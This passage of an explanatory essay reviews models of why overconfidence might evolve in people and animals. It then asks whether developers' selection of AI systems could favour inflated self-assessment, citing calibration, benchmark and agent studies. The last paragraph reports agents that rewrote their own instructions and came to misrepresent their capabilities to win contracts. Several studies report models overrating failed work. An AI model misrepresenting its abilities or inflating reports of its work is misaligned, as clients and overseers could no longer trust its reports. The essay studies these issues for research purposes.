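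Bénabou and Tirole doubt that evolution gave people a fixed optimistic bias, because confidence varies over time and between tasks, many people underrate themselves, and people work hard to defend their self-image against threats. Underrating oneself can also be useful. A student who needs only to pass an exam may stop working if she thinks she is brilliant, so a lower opinion of her ability helps her keep studying. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism.

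### Confidence that steadies the hand

In Compte and Postlewaite's own model, confidence matters even if it doesn't change how hard anyone chooses to work. They start by observing that fear of failing makes people shake, lose concentration or breathe badly, which makes failure more likely. Their example is a lawyer who decides which cases to take. Each case has a different cost, and winning is worth 1. The lawyer's chance of winning rises with the share of past cases he remembers winning, and he sometimes blames a loss on unusual circumstances and leaves it out of his record.

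Suppose that the lawyer would win 60% of his cases if he were never nervous, that his chance of winning is 0.4 plus a fifth of the success rate he remembers, and that costs are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If he remembers everything, he wins half his cases and knows it. If he leaves out three of every seven losses, he wins 53% and thinks he wins 67%. The table compares him, under these assumptions, with lawyers who decide differently.

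| Lawyer | Chance of winning | Takes cases costing up to | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Accurate, with a lower threshold for acting | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.111 |
| Overconfident | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.133 |
| Remembers mostly wins but judges his chances correctly | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.142 |
| Accurate and never nervous | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.180 |

The overconfident lawyer takes some cases that lose him money, but his steadier performance in the others earns him more than he loses. Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias always helps in the long run if confidence improves performance, because a small bias brings a gain in proportion to its size and almost no loss from bad decisions. A large bias can still do harm, and with these numbers, a lawyer who thinks he wins 83% of his cases earns no more than the accurate one.

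Unlike in Johnson and Fowler's contest, a lower threshold can't replace the false belief here, because it makes the accurate lawyer take more bad cases without calming him. A commitment device wouldn't help either, since he doesn't lack willpower. If he had another way to control his nerves, he would do better than the overconfident lawyer. The model therefore supports a false belief only if a person's steadiness depends on what he believes about himself and selection couldn't break that link. Compte and Postlewaite assume the link and do not model its origin.

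They consider a lawyer who knows that he forgets losses and corrects his estimate to allow for this. Thinking about the forgotten losses might make him nervous again, so he should correct only partly. They also acknowledge that people can fool themselves only so far, and expect self-deception to be easiest when results are ambiguous. A speaker can interpret a quiet audience as attentive, and a team member can blame the others. An animal that has just fled from a fight has less room for interpretation, so the model explains stage fright better than fighting.

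### Enjoying the prospect

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model (*Optimal Expectations*, 2005), people enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimistic beliefs make them happier before the result is known. They hold the beliefs that maximise their average happiness over time, counting both the anticipation and the result.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 0.5% chance of paying 100, so a buyer loses 0.5 on average. If she believes her chance is 2%, she expects to gain 1. The average of this expected gain and her actual average loss is 0.25, compared with 0 for someone who doesn't buy. She has to buy the ticket to enjoy the hope, because people in the model can misjudge how likely an event is but can't believe in an impossible one. Brunnermeier and Parker find that such people will buy assets that lose money on average, provided they offer a small enough chance of a large enough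 gain.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's main model, the false belief never improves a decision. The holder accepts worse results in exchange for more pleasant expectations, so self-control would improve her results but reduce her pleasure. She could have both if the belief didn't affect her decision. Optimistic people in the model save too little early in life, but someone whose employer fixes her pension contributions can expect to be rich without saving any less.

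Natural selection would favor pleasant expectations only if they led to more descendants. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that optimists in their model become more realistic when mistakes do more damage, that many economic environments reward risk-taking, and that happiness is linked to better health. Someone with accurate beliefs could also take risks, so only the link to health gives false beliefs an advantage over accurate ones. That advantage would have to outweigh the harm from worse decisions.

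### Overconfident people who help their group

People who copy one another waste information. Suppose a group has to choose between two places to settle, and each member's private impression is right 60% of the time. Members choose in turn and see the earlier choices. Once the first two have chosen the same place, the third should follow them even if her own impression disagrees, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the whole group relies on what the first two saw. A large group ends up copying the right choice about 69% of the time.

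Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people, whom they call entrepreneurs, help others by acting on their own information instead of following the herd, because their actions reveal what they privately know. If 25 of 100 people first act on their own impressions and the other 75 then follow the majority, the followers choose correctly about 85% of the time, and the whole group does so about 78% of the time.

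However, the 25 entrepreneurs are right only 60% of the time. In Bernardo and Welch's model, such mistakes make them die more often, so selection within the group works against them even though the group benefits. The share of entrepreneurs settles where these two forces balance. Unlike the earlier contest models, this one requires competition between groups that is strong enough to make up for the individual losses.

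Entrepreneurs with accurate beliefs could reveal the same information by deliberately ignoring the herd, but they would have to accept worse odds for other people's benefit. A group could avoid that sacrifice by asking everyone to state their impression before seeing anyone else's choice, so overconfidence is useful mainly where groups don't do this.

Evidence from real businesses is mixed. Preliminary results in *Overconfident entrepreneurs* suggest that overconfident founders add economic value by investing more in innovation, but are also more likely to borrow from expensive informal lenders. A study of 18 countries, summarised in Overcoming Bias' *Small Business Overconfidence*, found that belief in one's own skills was the strongest predictor of starting a business. Among those who started one, higher confidence was associated with lower approximate chances of business survival.

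Neither pattern proves that founders generally overrate themselves. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* models people as making random mistakes when they assess opportunities. Too many start businesses even if everyone is underconfident, because those who happen to overrate their opportunity are the most likely to enter. Successful founders in the model are also less confident than those who fail.

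### Does raising confidence improve performance?

As with persuasion, researchers can isolate the effect of confidence on performance only by raising confidence in a randomly chosen group, which the two-year survey of schoolboys did not do.

Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore tested the effects of optimism experimentally in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015). Their participants recommended optimism more for people carrying out a decision than for people still making one, apparently because they thought it would improve the results. When the researchers made some people more optimistic than others, the optimists persisted longer, but their performance improved less than participants had expected. This supports the first step in Bénabou and Tirole's argument, that confidence increases effort. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on whether the person would otherwise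 have quit too soon. Bénabou and Tirole cite a review which found that people with high self-esteem may keep working on unsolvable problems.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what people are confident about. Mira Fischer and Dirk Sliwka reported in 2018 that raising people's confidence in their ability to learn increased their motivation to learn, while raising their confidence in what they already knew reduced that motivation among those who knew a lot. The second result fits Bénabou and Tirole's example of a student who stops working once she thinks she will pass.

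Raising confidence can also make performance worse. In 2002, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues raised the confidence of about half of 87 students playing a logic game, and those students did worse in the next round. In a 2007 study, Donelson Forsyth and colleagues sent weekly emails to students who were doing badly in a psychology course. The weakest students' grades fell if the emails included messages meant to raise their self-esteem, but not if they contained only review questions. These are small studies of particular tasks, but they suggest that raising confidence doesn't reliably improve results.

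Compte and Postlewaite's model depends on confidence improving performance at a given level of effort. They cite a 1995 experiment by Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson in which Black students did worse on difficult verbal problems when told that the test measured ability than when told that it was a study of problem-solving. Steele and Aronson attributed this to anxiety about confirming a stereotype. But in 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues found no similar effect on girls' mathematics scores in a study of more than 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students. The two studies concerned different stereotypes, so the second doesn't refute the first, but it makes the general effect less certain.

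Compte and Postlewaite also cite studies of mood, which bear less directly on beliefs about ability. In one, people reacted faster after watching the Dutch football team win a championship than after watching film of an execution, though neither film gave them reason to think differently about their reaction times.

Confidence may affect what people attempt more reliably than how well they do it. Barron and Gravert (2018), in *Beliefs and actions*, raised some participants' confidence in their own ability and then let them choose how to be paid. They were more likely to choose pay that depended heavily on ability, which left those with low ability worse off.

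## Whether selection among AI systems could favour inaccurate self-assessment

In the models of people and animals, overconfidence spreads because the overconfident leave more descendants, win more territory or earn more. Developers copy some AI systems and discard others, which might also favour systems that overrate what they can do. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, and agents, which are language models that can also act, for example by running commands on a computer.

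Selection happens at several points. During training, a reward makes some kinds of answer more likely and others less. Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and have reason to release the version that scores best. Users and paid raters judge answers, and developers use these judgements in further training. Companies copy the models and instructions that work well and drop the rest.

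Because nobody can directly observe what a language model believes, if it believes anything, researchers ask it for its chance of success on each task and check calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and its actual success rate. Most of these tests measure how much the model overestimates its own performance, and few involve a rival.

### How developers' selection differs from natural selection

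Each part of Johnson and Fowler's contest has a rough counterpart here.

| Contest model | Nearest counterpart for AI systems | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | A point for a correct answer, a good rating, or release and copying | One system's point doesn't come at another's expense |
| Cost of a fight | Points or approval lost through a wrong answer | Graders choose this cost and often set it to zero |
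| Uncertainty about the rival | Uncertainty about whether one's own answer is right | There is no rival to misjudge |
| Variation in the bias | Different answers, versions and instructions | Developers create much of the variation on purpose |
| Inheritance of the bias | Later versions keep much of what earlier ones learned | Developers can change the trait directly |

The closest similarity between resource contests and AI benchmarks is that holding back goes unrewarded. A contestant that makes no claim leaves the resource to its rival or to waste, and a model that answers "I don't know" usually gets no credit. However, overconfident contestants do better when they are rare, while a guess on a benchmark earns the same credit however many other models guess. Nothing therefore stops guessing from becoming universal.

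A stag can't measure his own bias and correct it, and selection takes generations to do so. A developer can measure a model's calibration in an afternoon and then reward accurate estimates. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites a dispute over whether AI systems could evolve in uncontrolled ways, in which Maarten Boudry called them "domesticated, not feral". But breeders can accidentally make a harmful trait universal in a breed if they never check for it. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), AI developers are in this position, because training improves what they measure and they generally don't measure calibration.

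### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that grading favours overconfident answers. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, wanted to explain why models produce plausible falsehoods. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it knew, and got a different wrong date each time.

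Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that reproduces the patterns of its training text will therefore make some errors, even if the text contains none.

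The second part explains why later training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model with a 0.3 chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

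Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and have a 0.3 chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. One abstains on those 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses and averages 72, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer keeps the model that guesses.

The result reverses if wrong answers lose points. With a penalty of 3, a guess at 0.3 is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and the guessing model's total falls to −12. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, so that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

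They want this change in the main benchmarks and not only in special tests for falsehoods. A model that admits uncertainty might do well on one such test and still score lower than its rivals on the many others that influence which models people regard as best.

### What the grading selects

This argument shows that selection can favour confident answers, but not that it favours inaccurate self-assessment. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under all-or-nothing grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's estimate of its chance of being right. A model that correctly estimates this chance at 0.3 should guess, and so should one that wrongly estimates it at 0.8. A lower threshold for acting therefore produces the same behaviour as a false belief, as with the stag's allowance for a stronger-looking rival.

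All-or-nothing grading therefore doesn't depend on the accuracy of the estimate, so it neither rewards a false estimate nor removes one that arises for some other reason.

A stated penalty does distinguish the two models. If an error loses 3 points, the first model can work out that it should abstain. The second expects to be right 80% of the time, answers, and loses 1.8 on average. Varying the penalty makes the test stricter. Suppose the target *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, and an error loses *t*, which keeps the proportions that Kalai and colleagues propose. The model states a confidence *c*, which commits it to answering whenever *t* is below *c*. If its true chance is *p*, its average score is

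*pc* − *c*²/2

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. At a true chance of 0.3, a model that states 0.3 averages 0.045, while one that states 0.9 averages −0.135. The lottery in the Munich experiments worked on the same principle.

Developers can build such a rule into training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a small model trained with rewards of this kind against the same model trained only on whether its answers are correct.

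### How well models predict their own success

Whether models overrate themselves is a separate question from whether grading would make them do so. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily with capability among the Claude models, but not among the Llama or GPT models.

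Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the estimates affected decisions. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for a faulty one. The models could decline, and they saw the result of every contract they accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that declined only the tasks it would fail would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

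The models kept estimating their chances of success at above 50%, even after repeated failures, but some still learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time and making money, while GPT-4.1 had hardly changed and roughly broke even. In nearly all decisions, the models accepted a contract if their stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined it if it was below. Because the models were averse to risk, this threshold was higher than the 50% chance at which a contract breaks even.

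All-or-nothing grading alone would produce accurate estimates and a low threshold for accepting contracts. These models had inflated estimates and a cautious threshold, which is evidence of a bias in belief, or in whatever plays the role of belief in a language model. Two details weaken this evidence. The instructions told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could explain the caution. The models also gave the estimate and the decision in the same line, so the decision may have followed the estimate only for consistency.

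The models in that study are now several generations old. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied later ones on 100 software-repair tasks that can each take an agent up to about 15 minutes. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success at several points during the repair and again when it was finished, but it couldn't run any code.

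| Model | Quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished repair | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, and Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident by 10 points at the three-quarter mark. But the drop was mostly uninformative, because estimates fell by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Confidence recovered once there was a finished repair that looked plausible.

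Some of this optimism extends to other models' work. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge repairs by other models as well as their own. The GPT model rated its own repairs 23 points higher, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident about every model's repairs. Overconfidence doesn't make a contestant bolder if it overrates its rivals as much as itself.

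The same study shows that developers could easily correct the confidence estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a simple formula that rescaled the estimates to fit known results cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling doesn't help the model tell its good repairs from its bad ones, though, which the model could barely do in this study.

Newer models err in both directions. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on a programming benchmark by 20 percentage points on average and rated themselves highly even on tasks they failed. In a version of the test that asked for the estimate in a separate step, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated, typically by more than 10 points. On one task, both models put their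 score near 70% when they had scored 7% and 14.5%, so even a model that usually underrates itself can greatly overrate poor work. If a general pressure towards overconfidence were strong, two leading models tested in the same way should not err in opposite directions.

### Hard tasks, chosen tasks and debates

Many of these tests use tasks that models often fail, which exaggerates overconfidence, as hard quizzes did for Moore and Healy's participants. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of completing command-line tasks before starting them. GLM-5.2's estimates were 13 points too high on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder, while those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 and 41 points too high. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

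Difficulty can't explain all of it, since Qwen3.5-9B's gap on the easier benchmark was already almost three times GLM-5.2's. But a benchmark of tasks that current models fail will make most models look overconfident, and researchers have little reason to build one from tasks that models nearly always solve.

Letting the model choose its tasks adds a further distortion. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself a 62% chance on average but settled 10% of them. Even if its errors were random and unbiased, the model would tend to pick problems it had overrated, which would produce some shortfall, as can happen among people who start businesses. The 52-point gap is probably too large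 for this to explain all of it. The outcomes also came from an exploratory campaign without a fixed amount of effort, so they don't measure the chance of solving a problem in one standard attempt.

Language models also overrate themselves against opponents. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models and had each debater privately estimate its chance of winning after every round. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50%. They averaged 73% after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more, an extreme case of mutual optimism.

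Some of the excess confidence might come from models rating themselves above weaker opponents, but it persisted when each model debated a copy of itself. In those debates, the average estimated chance of winning rose from 64% to 75%. When the instructions stated that the chance was exactly 50%, the average started at 50% and still rose to 57%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception and opened at 43% on average against its copy, although its estimates varied widely. College debaters in a 2007 study averaged 65%, so the models were closer to people than to an accurate judge. The models had also learned from text written by people, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) mentions imitation of human ways of expressing uncertainty as a possible cause of overconfident estimates. If that is right, the bias could have appeared without selection among AI systems.

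### What later training does to calibration

Pretraining is a kind of selection that favours accuracy. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. If something happens 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.98, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives it 60%. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that could lower its penalty by rescaling its probabilities hasn't finished learning, so a well-trained one should be roughly calibrated.

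Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has different objectives from pretraining. In the standard example, from 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* concludes that post-training generally harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

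It also describes a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that resembles self-flattery more closely than most. Models that had been through this later training were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Because the answer is the same, difficulty can't explain the gap. The conversational format itself produces it, so the cause may be how assistants learn to treat the two sides of a conversation rather than a reward for rating themselves highly.

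More recent training experiments suggest that the damage to calibration varies and can be reversed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares several ways of training one small model on the same data. Reinforcement learning slightly reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.163 to 0.135, but mainly because the model got more answers right while staying as confident as before. Training on examples of good answers restored calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had harmed.

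*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models that already state similar confidence for everything tend to keep doing so even when training rewards calibration directly, because training can only reward the estimates a model tries. After such training, average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although the success rate was 39.1% lower. Natural selection likewise cannot act on a trait that does not vary. First training the model on a wider range of confidence levels introduced variation in its estimates and improved calibration across five methods without reducing accuracy.

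For agents, developers also have to decide what the estimate should predict. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state the chance that the whole task will succeed, because a long task has many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), such estimates predicted failure poorly early in long tasks and much better near the end, but were still substantially too high at the last step.

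### Whether raters and users reward confidence

Developers often train models on the scores of a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that when two answers were equally wrong, every reward model tested scored the direct one significantly higher than the hedged one. The reward models' accuracy in picking out the correct answer also fell by 22.6% on average when that answer expressed doubt. The researchers reduced this bias in every reward model they tested.

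Users show a similar preference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected answers from an AI partner. When the partner hedged only its wrong answers, people accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% without hedging, and their acceptance of correct answers did not change significantly. This hedging helped users, but a developer who counted accepted answers would see it as a decline. When the partner relied on its own imperfect estimate of its uncertainty, people accepted 49% of the correct answers it wrongly hedged, compared with 87% without hedging. That comparison rests on few cases, and the overall differences in this condition were not statistically significant.

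These pressures act on the wording. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewards wording directly, by counting how many of eleven expressions, such as "certainly" and "no doubt", an answer contains. A model could earn this reward and still give an accurate estimate when asked for one. Self-deception would help only if sincere confidence were more convincing than feigned confidence, as Trivers proposed for people, and a written answer has no voice or face to reveal that the confidence is feigned.

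Models sound surer than they should. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They hedged 11.1% of their correct answers, so hedging was somewhat informative, but 40.2% of the unhedged answers were still wrong.

### Populations of competing agents

One could test this directly by having AI agents with different inherited degrees of overconfidence compete and measuring which degree spreads. No published simulation seems to have done this. The closest is the market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues, in which agents inherit instructions rather than self-assessments.

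Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid 1 unit for each token, or piece of a word, that they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

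When agents were fined, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When they were charged for length, it fell from 37% to 10%, even though no agent was rewarded for inaccuracy, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" came to dominate. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so none of them could have planned this. In a third condition, which replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant.

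This matters for self-assessment because the market changed a trait that it didn't price. Grading that favours guessing might similarly raise a model's estimates of its own ability, if guessing and self-assessment are linked inside the model as length and accuracy were here. Nobody has shown that they are, and in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment the more capable Claude models were less overconfident. Every agent in the simulation answered in every round, so the simulation can't show how selection would affect the decision to abstain. Adding an option to decline, with a fine that changed from round to round, would test whether accurate estimates spread.

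Self-assessment must also affect what survives for selection to act on it. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), a language model proposed words in a guessing game and stated its confidence in each, while an evolutionary algorithm chose among the proposals. Switching off the self-reports made no detectable difference to the search, so selection in that system would have done little to make them more accurate.

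Inflated claims can spread where they win business. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their capabilities, which won them more contracts. This is closer to bluffing than to overconfidence, since an agent can overstate its ability to a client and still estimate it correctly. Each agent also revised itself, so the strategy didn't spread because some agents survived and others didn't.
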